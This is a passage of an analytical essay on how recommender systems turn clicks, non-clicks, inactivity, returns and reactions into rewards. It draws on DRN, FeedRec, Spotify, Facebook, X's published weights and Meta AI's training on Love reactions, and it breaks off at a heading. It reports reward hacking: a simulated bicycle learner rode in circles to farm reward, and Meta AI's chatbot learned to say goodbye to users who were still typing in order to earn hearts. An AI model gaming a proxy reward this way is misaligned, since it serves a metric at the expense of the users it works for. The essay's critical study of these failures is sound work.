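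An invented case, simpler than their model, shows why that is hard. On each visit to an app, a user finds three videos that she is glad to have watched. Each is worth 5 points to her on reflection, and every video she watches costs 2 points' worth of time, so the three leave her 9 points better off. She would like to stop there. But after the third video, and after every further one, there is a probability *p* that the preview of the next one draws her in. The average number of extra videos is

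$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and each of them costs her 2 points and gives her nothing. The table compares the original app with three possible changes.

| Version of the app | Videos she values | *p* | Average videos watched | Average net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| More tempting previews | 3 | 0.8 | 7 | 1 |
| More good videos | 6 | 0.5 | 7 | 16 |
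| Even more tempting previews | 3 | 0.9 | 12 | −9 |

More tempting previews raise her use from four videos to seven but reduce the value she gets from 7 points to 1. Adding good videos raises her use by the same amount and more than doubles the value. An A/B test that counts videos watched would score the two changes the same.

Once *p* rises above about 0.82, she would be better off not opening the app. If she realises this and deletes it, her use drops from around eight videos a visit to none. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where a series of changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Before they quit, every measure of use looks good to the platform.

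The model can't show how common such users are, but it does show that an altruistic platform makes the same mistake as a greedy one if it treats use as a measure of value. Whether more use means more value depends on the content available. If the videos that hold people longest are also the ones they value most, maximising use does no harm.

### What a non-click can mean

Non-clicks are harder to interpret than clicks because a non-click can have several causes. The user may have stopped scrolling before she reached the item. She may have seen it and decided against it, or already read the story elsewhere. Or the headline may have told her everything she needed, as "Trains running normally" would for someone who wants to know whether the trains are running.

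A non-click is a reason to show a user less of the same only if she deliberately rejected the story. She may instead have already known the story, which could be about her favourite subject, or the headline may have answered her question and so served her well. A reward of −1 for a non-click penalises all three cases equally. It even favours clickbait over a clear headline, since she has to click to get the answer that the clear headline would have given her.

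Strictly speaking, an item a user never saw is not a non-click, but a system that stores only clicks cannot distinguish it from an item she saw and didn't click. If the system treats everything unclicked as disliked, its estimates are worst for the kinds of item it has rarely shown. Suppose a news app has 100 articles about opera and 100 about football. It has shown one reader two of the opera articles, and she opened both. It has shown her 50 of the football articles, and she opened ten.

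| Topic | Articles | Shown | Opened | Opened, as a share of all articles | Opened, as a share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 100% |
| Football | 100 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 20% |

If every unopened article counts as a dislike, the reader seems to prefer football to opera by five to one. She seems to prefer opera when only the articles she was shown are counted. Two opera articles are very little evidence, so the app should show her more opera to find out. Instead, because it counts unopened articles as dislikes, it will show her less opera and count the articles it withholds as further dislikes.

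This particularly disadvantages people with minority tastes. A recommender with little data on a new user tends to start with what most people click on, so a less common interest, such as opera, has fewer chances to show up in her record, even if nobody has assigned it a low value.

Designers can reduce the problem by logging everything a service shows a user. *Towards the Evaluation of Recommender Systems with Impressions* (2022) discusses such logs, which separate items the user passed over from items she never had a chance to see. The logs are harder to interpret because search results and business rules, as well as the recommender, affect what appears. They also record what was on the screen, not necessarily what she looked at. Wen and colleagues' code can treat every non-click as missing information, which avoids inferring dislikes that don't exist but also ignores real ones.

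### How far behaviour can be trusted

Defenders of click rewards could accept most of this and ask what designers should use instead. Behavioural data is plentiful, whereas ratings and reviews are rare. It is also hard to fake, because watching a video takes more time than claiming to like it. And relying on what people do seems less paternalistic than relying on an expert's view of what is good for them.

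More data reduces random noise but doesn't correct a consistent bias. A million records of people clicking on the top item will give a very precise estimate of a number that is partly the effect of being at the top. Plentiful data becomes more useful when there is something to check it against. Lu, Zhang and Ma combined several kinds of behaviour, including viewing time and reading speed, with the quality of the news and the context, to predict whether readers actually liked the articles they had clicked on. Using these predictions in place of clicks significantly improved their estimates of satisfaction with a whole list of articles. Behaviour therefore contains a lot of information about what people like, but it doesn't follow that a reward function should count each click as one point.

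Users can also fake the behaviour that a recommender learns from. Zou and colleagues describe research in which people form theories of how a recommender works and then click on, like or hide things to steer it, even when these actions don't match their interests. For example, a user who has had enough cat videos for one week may skip one she would have enjoyed so that she isn't shown more.

People also differ in how readily they click. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. This difference doesn't necessarily change how items are ranked for any one user. But an A/B test adds up everyone's clicks, so a change that suits frequent clickers can win even if it makes the service worse for everyone else.

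The reply works best where users can judge an item before they choose it. A shopper comparing two kettles with the price and capacity on the screen knows roughly what she is getting, so her click is decent evidence of which one she prefers. The reply works much less well for a headline that hides the story, or for a feed where the next video starts unless the user stops it.

The worry about paternalism is the hardest to dismiss. An editor who decides that readers ought to want more foreign news is replacing their judgement with his own. But the standard in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is the user's own considered view, and a platform that rewards clicks also makes a choice, because it treats her impulses as what she wants. The considered view isn't always better, though. Someone who watches a silly comedy after a long day may be right about what she needs, even if she would have told a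 researcher that she prefers documentaries. The surveys that some services use to correct their rewards can also collect answers like hers.

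## Rewarding return and penalising inactivity

When a comedy ends, its viewer may close the app and go to bed. A system that adds up rewards over a whole evening has to assign a value to the time she spends away, even if that value is zero. That value determines whether her leaving counts for or against the comedy.

The table compares the total reward of three policies under four schemes, over an invented evening of 20 time slots. In each slot, a user clicks on an item, passes over one (a non-click), or is idle because she has left the app. Once she leaves, she stays away for the evening. Rewards are not discounted, so every slot counts equally. Policy X shows her some good items, and she leaves after ten slots. Policy Y keeps her scrolling all evening. Policy Z opens with something so off-putting that she leaves after one slot. Each scheme lists the values of a click, a non-click and an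 idle slot, in that order, and the highest total under each scheme is in bold.

| Policy | Clicks | Non-clicks | Idle slots | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.25, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 | **1.25** | −4 | −14 |
| Y | 4 | 16 | 0 | **4** | 0 | −12 | **−12** |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 | −0.25 | **−1** | −20 |

Y gets one more click than X, but the user also passes over nine more items. Without a penalty for non-clicks, Y wins. If each non-click subtracts a quarter of a click, the added penalties outweigh the extra click and X wins. If each subtracts a full click, all three policies score below zero, and the best is the one that makes the user leave before she can pass over anything else.

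Penalising idle slots as well removes that escape. A non-click and an idle slot now carry the same penalty, so keeping the user for another slot adds no penalty and might bring a click. The reward therefore favours keeping her for as long as there is any chance of a click. X scores −14 for an evening in which she liked the look of three items out of ten and had half her time free.

More generally, if *p* is the chance that she clicks in the next slot, keeping her for that slot pays when

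$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_n > r_i$$

This requires a click rate above 20% under (1, −0.25, 0), above 50% under (1, −1, 0), and above zero under (1, −1, −1). The earlier ratio ρ is the value of a non-click when a click is worth 1 and inactivity 0. X wins only when ρ is between −1/2 and −1/9.

### Where an episode stops

Learning algorithms often divide experience into episodes, each with a beginning and an end. A recommender's episode would most obviously end when the user leaves, because there is then nothing to recommend and no response to record. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains that algorithms have to set the value of the final state to zero, since no actions or rewards follow it. Ending the episode when the user leaves therefore gives time away from the app a value of zero, although nobody chose that value and it appears nowhere in the reward function.

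If the designer in the example picks (1, −1, −1) but the training software ends each episode when the user leaves, the sum omits the ten idle slots under X and the 19 under Z. The totals become −4 for X, −12 for Y and −1 for Z, so the system learns to drive her away, which is the behaviour the idleness penalty was meant to prevent. Under (1, 0, 0), stopping early doesn't change the totals. The two schemes therefore rank X, Y and Z in the same order when all 20 slots count, but in reverse order when the idle slots are omitted.

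If staying earns a positive reward on average, ending at zero has the opposite effect, because the recommender loses any remaining reward whenever a user leaves. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) describe a recommender tested at YouTube in 2019 that maximised total engagement time before a session ended. As they understand it, a session began when a user clicked on a video from the home screen and ended when she returned to it or closed the app. Nothing after that point counted, so a video that kept her watching for another hour but put her off opening YouTube the next day would have scored well.

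### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A designer might describe a small penalty for leaving as only a hint to help the system learn faster. A theorem establishes which hints are harmless, and experiments such as an attempt to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal showed why one was needed. In a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the 1998 account of that experiment. The researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

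Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Whenever the system moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *a* is the action and γ the discount factor. The theorem states that adding *F* to a reward function leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. A bicycle that gains potential by approaching the goal loses it again by turning round, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other addition can change the optimal policy, unless the designer knows more about how actions lead to new states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes that preserve optimal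 policies.

The proof comes down to cancellation. Over an episode that starts in state *s₀* and stops after *N* steps in state *s_N*, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If *U* is the original total, the new total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final potential depends on where a policy ends, so it can change which policy is best. To prevent this, it has to be zero wherever the episode stops. The 1999 result included this condition for undiscounted problems with a single final state. Grześ showed that it also applies to episodes with several possible endings, including those that the software cuts off after a fixed number of steps. In his counterexample, one ending is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000.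 With the potentials added, the worthless ending scores higher whenever the discount factor is above about 0.1.

The same thing can happen in the 20-slot example. Say the designer uses (1, −0.25, 0), under which X wins, and adds a potential of 2 while the user is in the app and 0 once she has left. Leaving then subtracts 2 points. X falls to −0.75 and Z to −2.25, but Y stays at 0 because under Y she is still scrolling when the evening ends, so Y now wins. If the designer follows the condition and sets the potential to zero at the end of slot 20, Y also loses 2 points and X wins again.

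Without discounting, a reward term that guides learning without changing the objective adds the same total to every policy. If the total penalty for leaving differs between policies by the end of a session, the penalty is part of the system's objective, whatever the designer calls it.

### DRN, FeedRec and Spotify

Published rewards for return make no claim to be hints. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DRN*, presented a news recommender that added a score for how active the user was to the usual reward for a click:

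$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{click}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{active}}$$

The activeness score starts at 0.5, decays over time, and rises by 0.32 whenever the user returns, up to a maximum of 1. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.32 so that one visit a day offsets the decay. The score falls from 0.5 to about 0.18 over 24 hours, and the next visit raises it back to 0.5.

But they count any request for news as a return. Three requests in quick succession take that same daily reader from 0.18 to the maximum, so the score can't tell someone who keeps coming back from someone who hasn't left yet. The weight of 0.05 limits the damage, though perhaps less than it seems to. In the live test, users clicked on only about 1% of the articles they were shown, so the average click reward per article was about 0.01. (At that rate, a penalty of more than about 0.011 per non-click would have made the average recommendation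 worth less than nothing.)

Zheng and colleagues tested DRN for a month on a commercial news app with 64,610 users. A version that planned ahead but ignored activeness had a click rate of 1.11%. Adding activeness lowered it to 0.89%, and adding a better method of exploration raised it to 1.13%. The articles that users clicked on also became more varied. The researchers describe the activeness term as helpful for keeping users active, but they report results for clicks and variety, not for how often users returned. They chose the settings, including the 0.05 weight on activeness, that gave the best click rate. Their discount factor of 0.4 also means that a reward five steps later counts for about 1% of its value, which is odd for a system designed to plan ahead.

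FeedRec, which Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, designed for the endless product feed of an online shop, rewards three things:

$$r_t = 1.0 \times \text{clicks} + 0.005 \times \text{items scrolled} + 0.005 \times \frac{\beta}{\text{days until return}}$$

The constant β scales the last term. The middle term rewards the system whenever the user stays and scrolls down, which makes a non-click slightly more valuable than leaving. Scrolling past 200 items adds as much reward as one click.

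The last term rewards quick returns, but very unevenly. Getting a user back one day sooner adds 45 times as much reward if she would otherwise have returned in two days as it does if she would have returned in ten. The formula therefore gives the most weight to speeding up the return of people who already visit almost daily, and very little to bringing back those who are drifting away, whom a shop would presumably worry about losing. During training, a simulator predicts after each item whether the user leaves and how long she stays away. The simulated episode stops when she leaves, so her absence affects the reward only through this prediction.

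The test used 17 days of shopping logs from JD.com, reweighted to estimate how each policy would have performed. Rewarding clicks alone gave an estimated 2.62 clicks per session, while rewarding quick return alone gave 3.72 and the full formula gave 4.03. The advantage of rewarding return over rewarding clicks is surprising, but the test involved no live users. The estimates of return time are also hard to take literally, because one comparison method has an average gap of 18.3 days when the longest gap in the data was 17 days.

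Zou, Song and colleagues assume that people return sooner when they are satisfied. They also test FeedRec in a simulation where returning depends on how varied the recommendations are. This test shows that FeedRec can find what brings simulated users back, but it can't show that real users who come back are satisfied.

The work at Spotify has much better evidence behind it. Maystre and colleagues noticed that the podcast a listener is most likely to try may not be the one she will still be listening to in two months. For podcasts she has never tried, they replaced the chance of a first listen with

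$$\text{score} = P(\text{tries the show}) \times \big(1 + \mathbb{E}[\text{return days}]\big)$$

where return days are the days in the next 59 on which she listens to that show again. As an illustration, a show that 10% of listeners would try, and return to once on average, scores 0.2. One that only 4% would try, but return to nine times, scores 0.4.

In the first test, a banner on the home screen recommended one show to each user. The old and new methods picked the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, the new method produced fewer first listens, but over 60 days it led to 32% more days of listening to the recommended show and 81% more minutes. The second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was up 1.7%, and the number of users who had found a podcast they stuck with was up 5.4%. Much of the benefit took weeks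 to appear, so a short A/B test would have underestimated it.

For shows a listener already knows, the method also estimates how much the recommendation changes her chance of listening, then multiplies that difference by the effect of one more listen on her future return days. This avoids crediting the recommender for listens that would have happened anyway, such as when someone plays the same news podcast every morning. DRN and FeedRec do not make this correction.

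These figures count days and minutes of podcast listening. They don't show whether more people kept using Spotify, or whether listeners were glad of the extra hours. The score also favours shows that release episodes often. A listener can return to a daily programme dozens of times in two months, but she has few reasons to return to a six-part documentary once she has finished it, even if she enjoyed it more.

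### Retention systems since 2025

More recent systems, like Spotify's, reward or predict a return to something in particular. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, models whether users will go back to the posts they save, either on the same day or within a week. It reports a two-month live test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited posts rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%, with the larger gains over seven days. Saves rose by less, so the gain did not come only from people having more saved posts to revisit. Such a revisit is fairly good evidence of interest, since the user chose first to keep the post and then to go back to it.

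Kuaishou has tried rewarding the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that the company first deployed to raise live-stream revenue, then tested on 20% of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. According to the paper, even a 0.02% gain reflects "millions of additional active users". That can't be right, because 0.02% is one user in 5,000, so a million extra users would require a service with five billion. The gain may still be real, since a very small effect can be statistically significant in a test with so many users.

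The gap between 0.021% here and 81% at Spotify reflects what each team measured more than the quality of their systems. One recommendation can easily change whether someone listens to a particular podcast, but it is only a tiny part of what determines whether they use an app next week. Maystre and colleagues list this poor signal-to-noise ratio among the main obstacles to rewarding long-term outcomes directly. Designers therefore tend to reward a shorter-term outcome and check retention afterwards.

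*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a live experiment on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service, from 10 November to 8 December 2025. It compared recommendations aimed at keeping users with recommendations aimed at producing as many matches as possible. A user counted as lost if they had been active before the test but not at all during it. This definition follows a fixed group of people, so it still counts unhappy users who leave, whereas an average over current users would omit them. The researchers also tracked whether companies were leaving, in case the service was keeping job-seekers while driving employers away.

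### What inactivity can mean

A well-defined measure of absence still doesn't reveal the reason for it. A user who has been inactive for eight hours may be asleep, or she may have found what she came for, got bored, or deleted the app. The recommender should do nothing in the first two cases, and the other two call for different responses.

A penalty for inactivity can reward a recommender system for delaying a user's sleep. If she sleeps for eight hours whatever the app shows her, the penalty for those hours lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't change which policy scores highest. But the app can affect whether she puts the phone down at eleven or at half past, and the system can increase its total reward by keeping her active for that half hour.

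Satisfaction is harder to capture, as an example from Zheng and colleagues shows. A reader called Mike is about equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and on a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Once he has read the alert, he won't need more news about the storm, whereas the basketball story will probably lead him to read more about basketball. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the system should recommend the basketball story because it brings more future reward. But Mike stops reading about the storm because the alert has told him what he needed to know. The alert earns less reward as a result, and the reward doesn't measure whether the alert helped him.

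A system can't immediately tell a bored user from one who has quit, because the two differ mainly in how long they stay away. Zheng and colleagues found that people usually returned to the news app in a daily pattern. A daily reader who is absent for three days might have quit or might be on holiday. Any cut-off for classifying users as lost will misclassify some people, and a short one gives the service a reason to disturb users who are only on holiday.

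The reward for inactivity also sets a value on whatever the user does instead. Over a fixed number of slots, adding the same amount to the rewards for a click, a non-click and inactivity does not change how policies rank, so (1, −0.25, 0) is equivalent to (1.25, 0, 0.25). In the second form, a slot the user spends elsewhere is worth a fifth of a click. Under (1, 0, 0) or (1, −1, −1), a slot spent having dinner with friends is worth the same as one spent passing over posts, and a scheme that penalises inactivity more than non-clicks values the dinner even less. The policy will be optimised for these relative values even if the designer has no view about how the user should spend that time.

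Placing a high value on time the user spends elsewhere doesn't fully solve the problem either. The scheme (1, −1, 0) is equivalent to (2, 0, 1), which gives an idle slot half the value of a click, and it selects the policy that drives the user away. Slot counts don't distinguish a user who left because she had what she wanted from one who left in disgust.

### Whether people who come back are satisfied

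The best argument for rewarding return is that it might distinguish users who left satisfied from those who left in disgust, since the latter are less likely to open the app tomorrow. Coming back also requires a fresh decision, often hours later and away from the screen, whereas continuing to the next video may require no decision at all. If users have both impulsive and considered preferences, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, returning should reflect the considered ones more than continuing to watch does.

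In the 20-slot example, suppose the user comes back the next day with probability 0.9 under X, 0.8 under Y and 0.2 under Z. If the designer adds a return bonus to the scheme (1, 0, 0), X beats Y when a return is worth more than ten clicks. With the bonus added to (1, −1, 0) instead, X beats Z when a return is worth more than about 4.3 clicks. If the bonus is large enough, X, the policy that lets the user go after ten slots, wins under both schemes.

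Now suppose she opens the app every morning out of habit, and returns with probability 0.9 under both X and Y. The bonus adds the same amount to both, so Y wins under (1, 0, 0) however large the bonus is. If Y's long evenings strengthen the habit and raise the probability under Y to 0.95, the bonus increases Y's lead. So rewarding return protects the user only to the extent that treating her badly makes her less likely to come back.

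There is some evidence that retention reflects something that viewing time misses. In the live experiment on regretted clicks, retention rose a little even though time on the platform mostly fell. But retention gives no early warning if users put up with a worsening service and then suddenly quit, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Returning is also less of a free choice for users when the service can prompt it. Douyin's notification system got people to use the app on more days by timing its messages, but its live test does not show that the extra visits were worthwhile.

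Autoplay raises the same doubt about whether people stay by choice. Spotify listeners skipped tracks less often when the tracks started automatically, which suggests that they may let music run without choosing it. But the tracks were not randomly assigned, and people may put on an album they like and leave it playing. Neither result comes from an experiment that turned the feature off for some users and later asked whether they preferred it that way, which would show whether the feature was convenient for them or kept them there compulsively.

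Return is also weaker evidence of preference when users lack alternatives. A shopper can easily switch to another online shop, so her return to one is decent evidence that she prefers it. But someone whose friends all organise their lives through one app may open it every day despite disliking it. A dominant service can have excellent retention for that reason alone, and since its users would return under almost any policy, rewarding return gives it little incentive to treat them better.

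On job-matching platforms, by contrast, satisfied users often leave. A person who finds a job through Wantedly Visit in October and doesn't open the app in November counts as lost, just like someone who gave up looking.

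## How platforms weight many kinds of response

Coming back is only one of the things a user can do. On a social network she can also like a post, comment on it, share it, hide it or report it, and a feed has to turn all of these into one number per post. The usual method is to predict the chance of each kind of response, multiply it by a fixed number, the response weight, and add up the results:

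$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{response } k \mid u, i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the post and *w* is the weight of response *k*. A trained model estimates the probabilities, and people usually choose the weights.

The people who set the weights decide how much of one kind of response is worth giving up for more of another. In an invented example, a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post P and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post Q, both chances are 0.02. If a like is worth 1 and a comment is worth *c*, P scores 0.10 + 0.01*c* and Q scores 0.02 + 0.02*c*, so Q ranks above P when a comment is worth more than 8 likes. With 1,000 such users, Q would get 10 more comments than P and 80 fewer likes.

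In the news app, every reader gave exactly one response, so adding the same amount to each value did not change the ranking. Here a user can like and comment on the same post, or do neither, so adding a constant can change the ranking. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 9, Q ranks above P by 0.20 to 0.19. Adding 1 to both weights puts P ahead by 0.30 to 0.24. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number still leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

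### Facebook's points

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. These points were multiplied by factors that depended on how the two people were connected. If a comment counts as much as 30 likes, Q outscores P by 0.62 to 0.40.

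According to the Washington Post, which also reported on internal documents in 2021, Facebook weighted each emoji reaction, including love, sadness and anger, at five likes from 2017, so an angry reaction added as much to a post's score as a loving one. The company cut the weight of anger to four likes in 2018. In 2020 it cut all the reactions to one and a half, and later that year it set anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two.

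The Post reported that after the cut to zero, people saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not fall. If so, the weight was not increasing engagement by then. The finding seems to cover only the last cut, from one and a half likes to zero, so it can't be used to judge the effect of the original weight of five likes.

### What Twitter and X have published

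Twitter released part of its ranking code in spring 2023, including its response weights. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics called the release "highly redacted". The company, by then renamed X, published new code in January 2026 but left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It published the weights on 13 August 2026 as part of a much larger release.

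The table converts both sets of weights into likes by dividing each weight by that of a like, which was 0.5 in both sets. The 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere, a vendor that reproduced Twitter's own table. The 2026 figures appear in a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), and in a fuller list in *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026).

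| Predicted response | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Repost | 2 | 2 |
| Reply | 27 | 10 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 150 | not listed |
| Following the author | not listed | 8 |
| Sharing by direct message | not listed | 10 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 40 |
| Negative feedback short of a report | −148 | −86.4 for "not interested", −117.6 for a mute, −62.4 for a block |
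| Report | −738 | −468 |

Engadget gives the 2023 value of a reply as 27 reposts, double the figure here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference. The 2023 weights, like the current ones, multiplied the predicted chances of each response, although a researcher quoted by Engadget describes the older system as adding up the likes and replies a post had already received. The main change is to the model behind the predictions, which is now a single large network that resembles a language model.

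By these numbers, X gives a reply much less weight relative to a like than Twitter did. Q would still score higher than P under the 2026 weights, but only slightly, at 0.11 to 0.10.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk through X's August code, counts about sixty predictions and several adjustments that X makes after adding them up. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and does the same to replies and reposts from people the user does follow. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. A visit to the author's profile adds nothing to the score. Time spent looking at a post adds 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

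A reply weight has the same flaw as Facebook's five points for any emoji, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. In August 2026, after a study criticised X's feed for promoting posts that provoke anger (covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026)), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, conceded that the reply predictor had been the largest source of such posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends.

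The change in the code is smaller than he described. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, but only for original posts between people who follow each other. The weight for a stranger's post is still 5, which the 0.75 multiplier reduces to 3.75. A 3% chance of a reply therefore adds as much to the score of a mutual follower's post as a 16% chance adds to a stranger's. X has changed whose posts benefit from replies, which may well reduce the anger in people's feeds. But the formula still does not distinguish a quarrel from a conversation, so a quarrel between mutual followers now scores higher than before.

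### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

That claim spread as soon as people divided X's penalty for a report, 234, by its weight for a like, 0.5. According to Antipov, X's engineers added a rebuttal to the code the day after the release. They explained that the weight multiplies the chance that the viewer will report the post, so a post does not lose 234 points each time somebody reports it. The weight is large because the chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, and a small weight would have no effect. If the chance is exactly a thousand times lower, the average report term is 0.234 for every 0.5 from likes, or a little under half as large.

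X is right about how the formula works, but one report still offsets 468 likes in the ranking. Suppose X can show a million users one of two posts, which differ only in that the second would get 468 more likes and one more report. If the predictions are accurate, the two posts' weighted sums, added up over those users, are equal. This is true even if the engineers picked 234 only because reports are rare, and never thought of a report as doing as much harm as 468 likes do good.

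The weights are hard to read as a list of what X cares about because some responses are rarer than others. A mute has almost twice the negative weight of a block, although blocking someone is more drastic. X may regard a mute as better evidence that the post itself was unwelcome, or its engineers may have been correcting for how often people do each, but the weights alone don't show which.

The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in 2023 because it lets people improve their own feeds by marking what they don't want. But a hostile group could use the same buttons against someone else. According to Antipov, X's code comments describe two protections. A negative response mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the user's home feed. A crowd that follows a link from a group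 chat to report a post should therefore have much less effect.

These protections probably stop the crudest attacks. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training, or the moderation systems outside the formula. A patient group could presumably also follow its target and wait for the posts to appear in its members' home feeds. Because the penalty is so large, the predictions also need to be accurate. A post with a 5% chance of a like and no other likely positive response scores below zero once the predicted chance of a report passes about 1 in 9,400, and X pushes posts with negative scores to the bottom. Chances that small are hard to estimate, so a modest number of false reports might matter, especially for people with organised opponents.

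Authors can also game positive weights. After reading the August numbers, Foreground Digital advised its readers to "make posts people forward". That is decent advice if it leads to more useful posts, but an author can also ask her followers to copy the link.

### What the release leaves out

In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. According to Antipov, they can run only reduced versions of the model on synthetic data. An anonymous inventory, *What's missing* (2026), lists the live model's trained parameters and the advertising auction among the parts X left out. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X also withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict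 whether a post breaks the rules. X said that publishing them would help people evade the rules.

Anyone can now look up that a reply is worth ten likes, but scoring a post also requires the live model's estimate of how likely a given user is to reply to it, which outsiders can't calculate. Nor can they confirm that the settings on GitHub are the ones in use, and some settings vary between experimental groups of users. The published settings can go out of date too. By 20 October 2026, Elon Musk had announced two more changes to the feed, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

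X has disclosed more than its rivals. In early 2026, Engadget described it as the only major social network to have published any of its recommendation code. Kuaishou's papers give reward values for parts of its system, and Facebook's point values became public only through a leak.

### How engineers choose the weights

Few engineers would claim to know by introspection that a comment is worth ten likes. A common alternative is to pick an outcome the company already tracks and give the most weight to the responses that go with it. If the outcome is time spent, the engineers can fit

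$$T \approx a + \sum_k w_k x_k$$

where *T* is a user's time in the app, *x* is how many times she gave response *k*, and *a* is a constant. Say each extra like goes with half a minute more in the app and each extra comment with five minutes. A comment is then worth ten likes and Q beats P. The ranking score has become a rough forecast of minutes, and comments rank highly because commenters stay longer. A company that cared only about conversation might arrive at the same weight, so the weight doesn't reveal which company it is.

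Some large recommenders use reinforcement learning to adjust the weights for each user, as Pinterest does with its formula for advertisements. Someone still has to choose weights for the reward that trains the learner, because that reward typically combines several responses too.

Choosing weights by correlation can also go wrong as it did for the marketplace's push notifications, where the same-day signal correlated positively with conversion across users but negatively across messages. Talkative people comment a lot and spend a lot of time in the app, but showing a quiet person a post she will comment on won't necessarily make her stay.

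Meta faced the same choice of what to count when it trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on users' reactions, although a chatbot writes its answers instead of picking them from a catalogue. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a response that indicated long-term satisfaction. They tested how well three candidates predicted whether a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after her first day, controlling for how many prompts she sent on that first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of heart emojis, which Meta calls Love reactions, was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team chose Love reactions partly because of this association and partly because their meaning seemed clear.

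They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by models trained on expert ratings, but each had a different weight on the predicted chance of a Love reaction. Each version received at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
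|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The team had picked the Love reaction as a signal because it correlated with people coming back, but training on it led the chatbot to end chats. People often give a heart to end a chat on a friendly note, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing, and both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions.

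The predicted chance of a heart also tended to fall when the chatbot rightly refused a request, since few people send a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter this, and judged that the version with a weight of 0.1 struck the best balance.

The live test measured Love reactions, not retention, and any effect on retention was probably tiny. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise moves the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the first-day figure means hearts per message, the correlation implies that this rise would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay. Han and colleagues say they use the reactions as a practical proxy and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself. But retention was a large part of the case for this proxy, and the training optimised the chatbot to get hearts.

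### Testing the weights

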